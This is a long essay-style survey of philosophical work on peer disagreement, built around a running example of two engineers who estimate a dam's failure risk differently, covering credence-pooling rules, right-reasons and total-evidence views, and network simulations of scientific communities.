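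Justin tries to answer Lord's objection by narrowing the principle, so that Rory sets aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in doubt. Rory and Max are peers about common historical knowledge, so she can't appeal to what everyone learns at school, but she can appeal to the magazine article. Whether she may dismiss Max then depends on her having read the article, which seems odd, and Justin admits that it is unclear where common knowledge ends. Christensen's explanation looks better for cases like this one. Justin's version wouldn't help the engineers either, because they are peers about the whole file, which contains everything either of them knows about the dam.

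Strong evidence alone doesn't justify dismissing someone who disagrees. In another of Christensen's examples, a friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and the two of you must add three six-digit figures to find its number. You do the sum and conclude that the ticket lost, as you were already almost certain it had. Your friend does the sum and shouts that he has won. Even though your evidence was excellent, you would be wrong to conclude that he can't add.

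### Several ways to meet in the middle

If the engineers accept all this and agree to give their two opinions equal weight, they still need a way to combine their credences into one. Weber describes the standard interpretation of equal weight as taking the arithmetic mean of the two credences, but other methods give very different results for the dam.

| Pooling rule | Chance that the dam fails this year | Where the rule fits |
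|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | about 10% | One of the two figures is right, and either is equally likely to be the one |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 1.6% | Both people read the same evidence, and each misjudged it by an unknown factor |
| Multiplying the odds (Upco) | about 0.025% | The two people have separate evidence and started from an even prior |

The arithmetic mean follows closely from the argument for conciliation. If the worried engineer thinks her 20% and her colleague's 0.1% are equally likely to be right, her estimate of the chance of failure is their average, 10.05%. The higher figure largely determines the mean, which would still be about 10% if her colleague had said one in a billion.

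*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) lists several faults in this rule. One is that the result depends on the order in which people consult each other. If the worried engineer averages with her colleague and then with a third engineer who says 5%, she ends at 7.5%. If she meets the third engineer first, she ends at 6.3%. The result also depends on whether people average before or after they take new evidence into account. Suppose a report arrives that is four times as likely if the dam is going to fail as if it is not. If the first two engineers each take the report into account and then average, they get 25%. If they average first, they get 31%.

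Jehle and Fitelson (2009) point out in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* that averaging can also leave a person's credences incoherent. Suppose the engineers regard each other as peers only about what happens if there is a flood. The worried engineer puts 10% on a flood in which the dam fails, 20% on a flood in which it holds, 10% on failure without a flood and 60% on neither. Her colleague's figures for the two flood outcomes are 0.1% and 9.9%. If the worried engineer averages only those, her four credences add up to 90%. She has to adjust the others too, and the rule doesn't tell her how. Jehle and Fitelson suggest making the smallest changes that bring the total back to 100%.

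The geometric mean works on odds. A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.1% is 1 to 999. Multiplying them gives 1 to 3,996, and the square root of that is about 1 to 63, or 1.6%. These odds are about 16 times lower than the worried engineer's and 16 times higher than her colleague's, which makes sense if each misread the same file by some factor and neither is more likely to be further off. It also makes no difference whether they pool before or after the new report arrives. But an extreme opinion has much more influence. If the colleague had said one in a billion, the pooled figure would be about 1 in 63,000.

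Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". Their ideal is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the worried engineer would treat her colleague's figure as evidence and ask how likely her colleague was to announce it if the dam was going to fail, and how likely if it wasn't. Nobody has opinions ready about every figure a colleague might announce, so they offer Upco as a shortcut. If two people have credences p and q, both should move to pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). For the engineers, that is 0.0002 / 0.7994, or about 1 in 4,000.

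This is lower than either engineer's figure, an effect that Easwaran and colleagues call synergy and argue is often reasonable. In one of their examples, two people sort male chicks from female ones by eye but can't say what they are looking at. One is 70% confident that a chick is male, and the other is 90% confident. If they are responding to different signs, each has a reason that the other lacks, so together they should be more confident than either alone. Upco gives about 95%, while averaging gives 80%.

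Multiplying credences can be exactly right, as Aumann's coin tossers show. Suppose both get heads, so each has a credence of 2/3 that the next toss will land heads. If they multiply their credences in each possible bias, their credence in heads rises to 3/4, the same as that of one person who had seen both heads. Dietrich proved that for opinions about objective chances, this multiplying rule, called Upco, in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains this property.

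The engineers read the same file, so they have no separate evidence to combine. An even prior is also a strange starting point for dams, which rarely fail. Suppose instead that both had started at 1% and then studied separate evidence. The worried engineer's evidence would have favoured failure by about 25 to 1, and her colleague's would have favoured safety by about 10 to 1. Combining the two gives 2.4%. If both had started at 0.1%, the colleague's figure would mean that her evidence favoured neither side, and the pooled figure would be the worried engineer's 20%. The same two opinions can therefore support anything from 0.025% to 20%, depending on a prior that neither engineer has stated. Easwaran and colleagues present Upco as a heuristic and modify it for people who share background knowledge.

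Multiplying people's odds is most misleading when many of them share a source. If ten engineers each put the chance of failure at 20% and someone multiplies their odds, the chance falls to about one in a million. But if all ten only read the same file, their agreement is mainly evidence that none of them made a careless mistake. People who trained together may also make the same mistakes, so even averaging their estimates helps less than it seems to. If the errors of any two of the ten have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as reliable as the average of two independent estimates.

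So the engineers shouldn't use Upco. Which of the other two rules they should use depends on what they think has gone wrong, and they may well disagree about that too. If they think either the historical comparison or the fault analysis is the right method, but can't tell which, they have a reason to say 10%. If they think both methods are rough, 1.6% is more sensible.

### Whether conciliation undermines itself

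Philosophers disagree about conciliation, and Christensen judged in 2009 that they were about evenly split. A conciliator who respects her opponents therefore seems to have to lose confidence in conciliation. Knoks, in *Conciliatory views, higher-order disagreements, and defeasible logic*, separates four worries here and considers two of them the most pressing: that she must give up her view by her own lights, and that the view gives her inconsistent instructions. (The other two are that a stubborn opponent could wear her down by disagreeing again and again, and that she can never settle on a stable view.)

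Having to give up a view doesn't show that it is false. Christensen gives the example of a rule of minimal humility, under which someone who has thought about a question for ten minutes should back down if a thousand better-informed people have all reached the opposite answer. If a thousand better-informed people rejected that rule, anyone who followed it would have to stop believing it, but it might still be a good rule.

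Elga (2010) raises a more serious objection in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, arguing that fully conciliatory views give incoherent advice and must be rejected. Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, recounts Elga's comparison with two consumer magazines. The editors of *Consumer Reports* tell readers to buy only toaster X, but also to follow only the advice in *Smart Shopper*, whose editors tell them to buy only toaster Y. Readers cannot follow both of the first magazine's recommendations. Similarly, an engineer whose colleague disputes both her 20% estimate for the dam and conciliation itself has a reason to lower the estimate. She also has a reason to doubt conciliation and, if she comes to reject it, to keep her estimate.

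Elga's solution is to conciliate about everything except how to respond to disagreement. He thinks this apparent special pleading is justified because any fundamental method of weighing evidence must assume its own correctness. Otherwise, it could require people to follow a rival method, which would contradict its own instructions. Jonathan Matheson proposes instead that people first settle which rule to follow. Someone with good reason to abandon conciliation should abandon it, and its other instructions then no longer apply to her.

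Gausselin describes a related case that neither solution covers. Tom thinks a philosophical theory is false, learns that his peer Jimmy accepts it, and suspends judgement. The next day Jimmy tells him, "I'm not your intellectual equal." Tom was 90% confident they were equals, and Jimmy is only 10% confident, so Tom moves to 50% and no longer believes that Jimmy is his peer. He has therefore lost his only reason for suspending judgement about the theory. Elga's exemption doesn't help, because whether Jimmy reasons as well as Tom is an ordinary factual question, and it would be foolish to be dogmatic about it. Matheson's ordering doesn't help either, because Tom isn't choosing between rules.

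Knoks, who had already discussed a simpler version of the case, models conciliation in a logic of default rules. An agent follows a rule to believe what her own best reasoning supports, unless something, such as a peer's disagreement, switches the rule off. As Gausselin reports, Knoks points out that the puzzle isn't special to conciliation, because it arises whenever someone testifies to something that implies his own unreliability. Gausselin thinks an incoherence remains, but some of it seems to come from taking Jimmy's remarks one at a time. Tom could instead ask how likely the theory is, given that someone with Jimmy's record both accepts it and doubts himself. That question has one answer, even if it is hard to work out.

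Another critic, Dixon, argues that no defence of conciliation can succeed, because some peers will dispute a premise of any defence, and the conciliator must then doubt that premise. Justin replies that this doesn't follow if conciliation means averaging everyone's confidence levels. If eight philosophers are 80% confident of a principle and two are 10% confident, the average is 66%, which might still justify accepting it. But this reply depends on most philosophers favouring the principle. If they are evenly split, as Christensen thought, averaging would leave the conciliator near 50%.

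### Scepticism and self-trust

Elga himself raises two further objections. The first is that when people one regards as peers hold many different positions on a controversial question, equal weight means thinking each position, including one's own, unlikely to be right. This seems to require anyone with convictions about politics, philosophy or disputed science to "kiss them goodbye". The second is that if someone has 99 peers, her own careful study of the question counts for only one part in a hundred, so she might as well send out a poll.

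The complaint that giving weight to peers' opinions means settling questions by poll is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose an expert disagrees with 99 others. If they reached their opinions independently and are as good at this as she is, it is hard to see why her opinion should count for more than one of a hundred. But experts' opinions usually aren't independent. If many of the 99 took theirs from the same two or three books, their number overstates the evidence they provide, and someone who has worked through the question afresh should count for more.

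Elga denies that his view leads to wholesale scepticism. One way to resist that conclusion is to question how many peers people have. A socialist and a libertarian may each admit that the other is as clever and well read as they are, but still expect the other to be wrong when they disagree about taxation. Neither then accepts the first premise. However, the more disputes this reply covers, the less guidance the equal weight view gives on ordinary disagreements. The reply may also be too lenient, since people often base those expectations on the very opinions in dispute, which the independence principle was supposed to exclude. And it doesn't help people who can't tell which of them is better placed to judge, since they are in much the same position as peers.

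Some loss of conviction may be the right result, and it needn't leave people without an opinion. An engineer who changes her estimate from 20% to 10% or 1.6% still has a definite view about the dam. Conciliation also doesn't require her to doubt everything she might be wrong about. She can trust her own judgement in general and still take it seriously when someone equally capable disagrees.

### A wider question about fallibility

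Justin defends conciliation mainly by arguing that many objections to it aren't really about disagreement. He divides the view into four claims. The first three are that peers are equally well placed to be accurate, that one must respect some form of the independence principle, and that each peer's belief deserves equal weight. The fourth, which he calls first-order import, is that evidence that one's reasoning is unreliable should change one's belief about the question itself. He argues that critics who accuse conciliators of ignoring evidence or of undermining their own view are mostly attacking this fourth claim, and that it applies far beyond disputes between peers.

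In one example, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her co-pilot points out that at their altitude they risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning without making people feel impaired. Pilots with hypoxia get such calculations right only half the time. Some philosophers think she should stay confident if her calculation was in fact correct. Others think she should lower her confidence even then, and still others think she faces a dilemma in which every response is in some way irrational.

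Justin concludes only that conciliation probably follows if evidence of one's own unreliability should change one's beliefs. He concedes that if such evidence should change them only slightly, the conciliatory view would fail. Even so, anyone who thinks the pilot should doubt her fuel calculation needs to explain why the worried engineer shouldn't doubt hers. A steadfast philosopher can answer that neither should, but that answer is much harder to accept for the pilot.

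### Whether one owes it to the other person

In 2013, Fabienne Peter offered a different explanation of why peers should conciliate. She argued that people who deliberate as equals are accountable to each other, so a peer's disagreement has a force that ordinary evidence lacks. She modeled this on a distinction drawn by the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If someone is standing on your foot, you can point out that it hurts, which gives him a reason to move. You can also demand that he get off, and then he owes it to you. On Peter's account, a peer who disagrees with you is in something like the position of the person making the demand.

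Chaturvedi and Kashyap replied in *Conciliation without Command* (2026) that conciliation needs no such demand. They compare two cases involving Gargi, an expert logician who is 90% confident that a conclusion follows from its premises. In one, an equally good logician is only 10% confident. In the other, Gargi learns that she has taken a drug that leaves people right only half the time on such problems. In both cases she should drop to 50%, and she would be begging the question if she cited her own proof as evidence that she was reasoning well. Since she owes nothing to the drug, her reason for lowering her confidence in that case cannot depend on such a demand.

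The two cases differ somewhat, as Chaturvedi and Kashyap recognise. Suppose you answer 28 to a multiple-choice question and your peer answers 25, when the other options were 23 and 29. You should now be less confident of 28, but also think 25 more likely than 23 or 29. A warning about a drug would give you no reason to favour 25. Similarly, such a warning would give the worried engineer a reason to distrust her estimate of 20%, while her colleague's 0.1% gives her a reason to lower it. This difference still doesn't support Peter, since a reliable colleague's answer is evidence whether or not one owes her anything.

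They leave room for other kinds of duty. They discuss Ripley Stroud's argument that people have a moral duty to conciliate out of respect for a peer's authority on the question. Drawing on Will Fleisher's account of inquiry as a shared practice, they also suggest that co-authors or members of a scientific field may owe each other answers to their objections. An engineer who ignored her colleague's memo might wrong that colleague even if the memo contained nothing new, but she could fulfill a duty to reply without changing her estimate.

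Chaturvedi and Kashyap's best argument concerns absent peers. If the colleague had died and left a notebook containing her estimate of 0.1%, she could make no demands on anyone, but the worried engineer would still have the same reason to reconsider her own estimate of 20%.

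## When it may be rational to keep one's view

Conciliatory philosophers say that every disagreement with a peer requires some change of view. *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2012) points out that their critics claim only that some disagreements don't, so a critic needs just one convincing exception. To find one, some critics deny that either peer must have made a mistake, and some deny that the two are in equal positions. Others object to the independence principle and think the disputed evidence can itself show who went wrong.

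### Having read the evidence correctly

Suppose the dam file supports 20%, the worried engineer read it well, and her colleague reached 0.1% by misreading it. According to the right-reasons view, she may keep her estimate and her colleague should change his. Kelly (2006) defended this view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*. He accepts that the two were equals before they opened the file. But one of them has now judged it better, and he asks why that shouldn't justify treating their estimates differently. Two chess players of equal skill don't always draw, and the winner of one game needn't conclude that she is the stronger player. Similarly, the worried engineer can think that her colleague got this dam wrong and still regard him as an equal.

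Kelly denies that evidence of who erred must be independent of the dispute. The obvious objection is that the colleague can reason in exactly the same way. Kelly grants this but says that only one of them would be reasonable. Working out which one may be hard, but, as Kelly puts it, "life is difficult". Elgin worries that someone who can dismiss a peer so easily has no reason to recheck her own work. Kelly's view also gives the worried engineer little guidance, because she can't apply it until she knows who read the file correctly.

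Kelly also suggested that counting a peer's opinion might mean counting the same evidence twice. An insurer charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly. If it could observe how recklessly a particular teenager drives, it would learn nothing more from her age. Perhaps a colleague's opinion likewise adds nothing once one has all the evidence behind it. Kelly didn't think this decisive, and the comparison has an important weakness, because the engineers disagree about what the file supports and can't simply observe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that when a forensic expert concludes that the evidence shows guilt, her conclusion seems to be further evidence of guilt and not a repetition of what she examined.

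Kelly argued that even if peers' opinions do count, two opposed opinions cancel out, so belief should rest on the original evidence. Jonathan Matheson replied that one's own opinion had already been counted before the peer spoke. Suppose the odds of a hidden fault start even, the file raises them to 4 to 1, and a competent engineer's verdict that there is a fault multiplies those odds by 3. The file and her own verdict together give the worried engineer odds of 12 to 1, or 92%. Her colleague's opposite verdict cancels hers and returns the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, so she ends up less confident than she was before the disagreement.

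Kelly also compares actual dissenters with possible ones. If a tyrant killed everyone who favoured one solution to a philosophical puzzle, we would learn nothing about the puzzle from the survivors' agreement. Kelly then imagines a world without a tyrant, where everyone who has studied the puzzle happens to prefer the same solution. He doubts that a student there should believe anything different from a student in a divided world, since both have the same arguments. That seems right if the student knows that the agreement is an accident. But normally she wouldn't know this, and the number of careful people an argument convinces would be some evidence of how good it is.

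Titelbaum's *Rationality's Fixed Point* gives a different argument for the right-reasons view. His Fixed Point Thesis holds that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves mistakes of rationality. An earlier draft, *In Defense of Right Reason* (2012), derives this thesis from the premise that akrasia, holding a belief while thinking it irrational to hold it, is irrational. Suppose that 20% is the only rational response to the file, but that the colleague's dissent could make it rational for the worried engineer to think that 20% is irrational. The engineer would then have to either give up the estimate that rationality requires or hold it akratically. Titelbaum avoids this dilemma by denying that any testimony could make the false belief about rationality rational.

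*It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) opposes Titelbaum's thesis. It starts from the platitude that a belief on any subject can be rational and still mistaken, whereas Titelbaum has to make an exception for beliefs about rationality. His draft also defends requirements of logical omniscience, which no human meets. His standard may suit an ideal reasoner, but it is less useful to a diner who adds up a bill correctly and then hears a different total from someone equally good at arithmetic. Most people think the diner should become less confident in his total, even though it is right.

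### Counting the evidence as well as the opinions

Kelly later gave up the right-reasons view. In the example he used against it, a mathematician working alone proves a famous conjecture and rightly becomes almost certain of it. She shows the proof to her colleagues one by one, and each independently judges it unsound, until the whole profession has rejected it. Although the proof is sound, she can't reasonably remain almost certain. The first colleague's verdict must also have counted for something. Giving a peer's opinion no weight means treating it as certain that the peer is the one who erred. If she could have done that with the first colleague, she would have gone to the second as confident as ever and could have ignored that verdict too, and so on through the profession.

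Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, instead proposes the total evidence view, on which what one should believe depends on both the original evidence and the higher-order evidence that peers' opinions provide. As in his earlier view, one need not set the disputed evidence aside when deciding how far to move. Suppose one person has a credence of 80% in a hypothesis, another has 20%, and the evidence they share supports 20%. The equal weight view requires both to move to 50%. Kelly accepts that the person at 20% should move somewhat, but finds it implausible that she must move as far as the person at 80%, who misjudged the evidence.

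The objection is stronger when the two people nearly agree. Two people study evidence that supports a credence of 30%, but both badly misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. If they average, they end at 80%, which seems to be reasonable on the equal weight view. Kelly argues that the same logic should apply to one person alone. Hers would be the only opinion available, so a credence of 70% would become reasonable as soon as she held it.

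Conciliators can reply that averaging is the right response to learning a peer's opinion, even if the resulting credence inherits an earlier mistake. Jack, for example, was wrong to think there was an intruder, but he still reasoned well when he searched upstairs and then suspected the ground floor. Kelly answers that once the person at 80% and the person at 20% have compared notes and both moved to 50%, they have the same evidence and the same credence. It would be odd to call one credence reasonable and the other not.

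Another reply is that two careful people who independently make similar mistakes have strong but misleading evidence for their conclusion. Kelly partly agrees. He thinks that if many reliable people independently committed the same fallacy, they could reasonably believe the conclusion after learning that the others had reached it too. He and the conciliators therefore differ mainly over how many opinions it takes to outweigh the evidence.

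The number of experts on each side is good evidence only if their opinions are independent. Kelly cites G. A. Cohen's observation that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation mostly accepted a sharp distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was a coincidence, and Kelly thinks Cohen should sharply discount the number of philosophers on both sides.

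Kelly can also use the total evidence view to answer Elga's argument about the racegoers. Elga showed that someone who stays 70% confident in every dispute will eventually "discover" that she is the better judge. On Kelly's view, no fixed level of confidence is right for every dispute. The racegoers have only their visual impressions to go on, and these balance, so both should suspend judgement. In other disputes the evidence favours one side. For example, a student might seem sensible at the first meeting of a seminar, then spend the term defending his opinions with flimsy arguments. Another student could reasonably stop regarding him as a peer because of those arguments alone. Kelly thinks that Elga's reasoning would forbid this. But he admits that a dogmatic listener who failed to see the merit in good arguments might feel just as sure that they were flimsy.

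This admission limits how much the view can help the worried engineer. She may stay closer to 20% than the pooling rules suggest if she has read the file correctly, and should move further if she hasn't, but she can't tell from her own perspective which is the case. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues that equal weight is itself a version of the total evidence view. On this account, even someone whose credence was initially correct should give a peer's opinion the same weight as her own, because the peer's dissent is part of her evidence. Everyone in the debate agrees that all the evidence counts, but they disagree about how much the file itself should still count once two equally able people have read it differently.

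### When a friend's answer is absurd

Both sides have tested their accounts on a variation of the restaurant case. You work out that each of the five diners owes $43, or $215 in total. Your friend, who is normally as good at this as you are, says each person owes $450, which is more than your total for the whole table. Christensen and Elga think you should take an answer of $45 very seriously, but they agree that you can more or less dismiss $450.

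Kelly's explanation is that you know the total, and it rules out $450 whatever your friend thinks. Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view is instead that the better justified a belief was before the dispute, the less one needs to move. In her example, she remarks that two plus two makes four, and a colleague of six years' standing denies it. Lackey sees no need to become less sure. One of them must be malfunctioning badly, and she has what she calls personal information, since she can tell that she is sincere and alert but knows much less about his state. Together with her strong justification, this information makes it reasonable to conclude that he isn't her peer after all. Lackey therefore rejects the independence principle, as her confidence in the disputed sum is part of her reason for no longer counting him as a peer.

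However, high justification isn't enough by itself to make keeping your view rational, as Christensen's lottery example shows. You calculate that your friend's ticket lost, and he calculates that it won. Suppose each of you gets such a sum wrong one time in twenty, and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. A mistake would then make a losing ticket look like a winner only about once in twenty million tries. His result alone would therefore make it about 95% likely that he had won. Your conflicting result lowers this to about 50%, still far above the one-in-a-million chance before either of you did the sum.

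The $450 answer is different because no correct calculation could produce it. A share can't exceed the whole bill, and nobody is disputing the bill. A conciliator can use that fact without relying on the disputed arithmetic, and she can use Lackey's personal information too, since how alert you feel is independent of what the shares are. The extreme case therefore doesn't force anyone to give up the independence principle. It does show that a peer's general reliability can count for very little on a particular occasion. (Even then, his working may be worth a look. If he put the decimal point of $45.0 in the wrong place, he has given you some reason to doubt $43.)

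The engineers are not in this position. Neither 20% nor 0.1% is an absurd estimate for an ageing dam, and neither engineer had strong justification for their figure before they compared estimates. So even on Lackey's view, both should revise theirs.

### Trusting one's own judgement

Comparing disagreeing peers to thermometers treats each person as an instrument for detecting the truth. David Enoch argued in 2010 that one can't treat oneself as merely one more instrument. The worried engineer can't stand back from her own judgement and compare it with her colleague's, as she could compare two thermometers, because she needs that judgement to decide how reliable her colleague is and what to make of the colleague's figure. When she rereads the file, she sees dangerous seepage and thinks her colleague has underrated it, rather than merely noticing that one of two instruments still reads 20%.

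The Stanford Encyclopedia groups Enoch with other philosophers who appeal to self-trust, including Ralph Wedgwood, who thinks a kind of egocentric bias is rational. On this view, people have a fundamental trust in their own faculties that they can't have in anyone else's. The two positions may look symmetrical to an outsider, but each engineer judges them from inside the disagreement.

One reply is that the worried engineer's own perspective includes both the seepage and her judgement that her colleague is as able as she is and has read the same pages. That judgement gives her a reason of her own to reconsider. A second reply is that self-trust would seem to justify novices in keeping their views as well. A patient can't escape his own perspective either, yet he shouldn't prefer his reading of a scan to the radiologist's. Enoch seems right that the engineer has to use her own judgement to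 settle how far to revise her view, but she may well conclude that she should revise it a great deal.

Peter van Inwagen appeals to an incommunicable insight, which means that the two peers don't have the same evidence. Michael Huemer has a related view, that an experience is stronger evidence for the person who has it. Both views face the difficulty raised by Feldman's example of the dean on the quad, in which each person has private evidence. Each needs a reason to think their own is more trustworthy, such as a good record of spotting dangerous cracks, and people rarely have such a record for their philosophical insights.

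Alvin Plantinga argues that if a claim still seems true to someone who has heard a peer deny it, believing it may be the best that a fallible person can do. But appearances can persist after one has good reason to distrust them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. People who trust the ruler are still relying on their own experience, since reading the ruler is also an experience.

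Elgin defends keeping one's view on more unusual grounds. She finds David Lewis's infinitely many real worlds so incredible that she can't believe in them, or even suspend judgement about them. Since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, she argues, she has no duty to revise her view. In her view, people can influence their beliefs only indirectly, by cultivating habits of mind that make them more or less responsive to other people's reasons. This argument may excuse someone who can't change her mind, but it doesn't make her belief any better supported.

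### When the evidence allows more than one answer

Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence makes only one level of confidence in a claim rational. Permissivists deny it. Douven (2009) describes how some philosophers argue from uniqueness to conciliation. If only one response to the evidence is rational, at least one of two disagreeing peers has responded irrationally. Each has as much reason to suspect herself as to suspect the other, so neither can rationally keep her belief.

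If uniqueness is false, this argument fails at the first step. Kelly imagines two people who have the same evidence about a hypothesis. One has a credence of 70% and the other's is slightly lower. Both credences are reasonable, and each person has recognised all along that the other's credence would be reasonable too. When they meet, neither learns of any mistake, so it is hard to see why either should change their credence. Kelly thinks uniqueness is false. In Bayesian terms, it implies a single rational prior, and even Bayesians who put strict limits on priors rarely go that far. But he grants uniqueness for the sake of argument when he makes his case against equal weight.

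Christensen, like Justin, replies that a peer's dissent can be evidence of inaccuracy even when nobody has been irrational. For example, if two forecasters with equally reasonable priors put the chance of rain at 80% and 40%, one will have a better Brier score, which measures accuracy, whether or not it rains.

| | Forecast of 80% | Forecast of 40% | Average of the two scores | Score for the midpoint, 60% |
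|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| It stays dry | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Lower scores are better, so the midpoint's score beats the average of the two forecasters' scores whatever the weather. Anyone who expects the forecasters to score equally well should therefore expect a forecast of 60% to score better than either of theirs. The arithmetic is the same whether or not both forecasters were rational.

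The more confident forecaster might answer that she doesn't expect them to do equally well. By her own credence of 80%, her expected score is 0.16 and her colleague's is 0.32. But then she no longer thinks he is as likely as she is to be accurate about tomorrow. She needs a reason for that, and it isn't enough that her prior was permissible, because his was too.

Permissivism is also most plausible for small disagreements, where it matters least. We can easily accept that one file could support both 5% and 6%. But if the same file could support both 0.1% and 20%, the evidence would barely constrain the answer, and the engineers might wonder why either of them should be confident of her own figure.

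### What makes a case easy or hard

The ordinary restaurant case is easy because the friends have a long record of doing such sums, including times when they disagreed, and neither has any reason to trust tonight's answer beyond having worked it out. If one of them had checked her sum twice on paper while the other only glanced at the bill, she would have independent grounds for confidence and could stay closer to her own figure. If her friend's answer were $450, her grounds for trusting her own figure over her friend's would be overwhelming.

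It also matters how much one knows about the other person's record. Kelly notes that people's records are much easier to compare in weather forecasting than in metaphysics. A forecaster who has disagreed with a colleague on hundreds of days knows how often he was right on those days, so one more dispute should hardly change her opinion of him. The seminar student had only one meeting to judge by, so a term of weak arguments could reasonably change her opinion. Equal records aren't enough if both are poor. In one of Elgin's examples, two people who know almost nothing about economics disagree over whether Liberia's use of the US dollar weakens it. They may well be peers, but neither should be confident.

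Both engineers are competent, but neither has a track record on dams like this one. The worried engineer prefers her figure mainly because she objects to treating the three faults as independent, and that objection is itself in dispute. They could find out more by applying both methods to old inspection files from dams whose later history is known, or by giving the calculations to a third engineer who hasn't heard either figure. If the worried engineer's method did much better, she could stay near 20% without relying on the disputed reasoning. Until they run a check like this, she has as little justification for staying there as her colleague has for staying at 0.1%.

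## What a research community gains from disagreement, and what a deadline changes

Suppose the two dam engineers settle on a shared estimate and then both use the same method on the next dam. Nobody will find out whether the other method was better. Their profession would learn more if one of them kept comparing old dams and the other kept analysing faults. So a response to disagreement that makes sense for each engineer could be bad for dam safety as a whole, at least while there is time to learn from the results.

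### The puzzle of scientific disagreement

In *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) describe two kinds of advice that seem to conflict. Many epistemologists tell a scientist who disagrees with a peer to conciliate. Philosophers of science often defend scientists who refuse, because a field that agrees too early may settle on a false theory.

Their main example comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Johan Giesecke, an emeritus professor at the Karolinska Institute, was advising Sweden's public health agency. Neil Ferguson led Imperial College's COVID-19 response team and sat on the British government's scientific advisory group. The two disagreed about the infection fatality rate (roughly the share of infected people who die) and about whether strict measures, such as closing schools, would much change the number of deaths in the long run. They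 argued their cases in newspapers and online magazines, and neither gave way.

Cocchiaro and Trpin reject the excuse that the two weren't peers, because both had strong public credentials and were looking at more or less the same data, mainly from China and Italy. Scientists also treat one another as equals in practice. For example, experts who assess grant applications for the European Union often average their scores, as if they considered everyone on the panel an equally good judge.

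Another excuse for keeping an estimate when a peer disagrees is that the early data allowed more than one reasonable estimate. Cocchiaro and Trpin give Christensen's reply that the peer's disagreement can still be evidence that the estimate is inaccurate. They also reject judging a peer less reliable just for disagreeing.

Ferguson's claim in April 2020 that most epidemiologists agreed with him is a more promising defence. Cocchiaro and Trpin doubt that he was in a position to know, since much of the relevant research had not yet been peer reviewed. The epidemiologists he knew may also have shared his background, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Even if most epidemiologists did agree with him, that would have excused only Ferguson for holding firm, and would have given Giesecke more reason to change his view.

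Cocchiaro and Trpin reject these excuses, but argue that scientists also have good reasons to hold out. The chemist Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, despite strong evidence against it. Many naturalists resisted Darwin's theory until they died. Such people keep alternatives under investigation and force the majority to answer objections, even though they can look irrational.

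Cocchiaro and Trpin therefore think that both norms apply, and they list four factors that affect which should prevail. Holding firm is easier to justify when more evidence is on the way, and when the field would otherwise lose a line of research. The third factor is urgency, which they think can favour either response. The fourth is scientists' values, such as a preference for caution or for minimal government interference. Cocchiaro and Trpin add that the influence of these values may explain why a scientist holds firm without showing that the evidence justifies it.

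Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that Giesecke and Ferguson may well have been rational to keep their views, partly because their firmness may have encouraged different lines of research and helped to test two public health strategies. But governments carried out those strategies, and either man could have kept gathering evidence for his position while becoming less sure of it. The test also did harm. Cocchiaro and Trpin quote a review reporting that, according to several studies, stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll in Sweden.

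### How a group can agree too soon

Part of the case for keeping one's view despite disagreement comes from computer simulations. Zollman introduces his simulations in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with an example of four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment and a new one. Everyone already knows how well the old treatment works, so only trying the new one produces new information. Each researcher uses whichever treatment she thinks is better.

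The new treatment is better, but the two researchers who try it both get disappointing results. Each such result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. When the four share their results, each multiplies her odds that the new treatment is better by 2/3 twice, once for each disappointing result.

| Researcher | Credence at the start that the new treatment is better | Treatment she uses | Credence after both results |
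|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | Old | 18% |
| B | 49% | Old | 30% |
| C | 51% | New | 32% |
| D | 66% | New | 46% |

All four now prefer the old treatment, so they will get no more evidence about the new one, and they have lost a better treatment for good. None of them reasoned badly. They were unlucky, but not extremely unlucky, since two such results would occur 16% of the time even though the new treatment is better. If D had seen only her own result, she would have dropped to 56% and run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

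Zollman's simulations use a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, and they repeat this process many times:

1. Each simulated researcher starts with a random credence that the new option is better than the old one.
2. She uses the option she currently thinks is better.
3. She sees her own results and those of her neighbours, the researchers she is in contact with.
4. She updates her credence by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

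A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old option, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure of the new one. The old option succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, so it is easy to be misled.

Zollman compared a ring, in which each researcher sees only the results of the two people beside her, with a complete network, in which everyone sees all the results. He also tried a wheel, which is a ring with one member in contact with all the others. The ring settled on the better option most often and the complete network least often, with the wheel in between. But the complete network was by far the fastest. He found the same trade-off across all possible networks of three to six researchers. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. The five fastest were complete or nearly complete.

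In a complete network, everyone sees a run of unlucky results at once, and they may all give up on the new option. In a ring, those results discourage only a few neighbours while others go on testing. Good results spread just as slowly through the ring, which is why it takes so long.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

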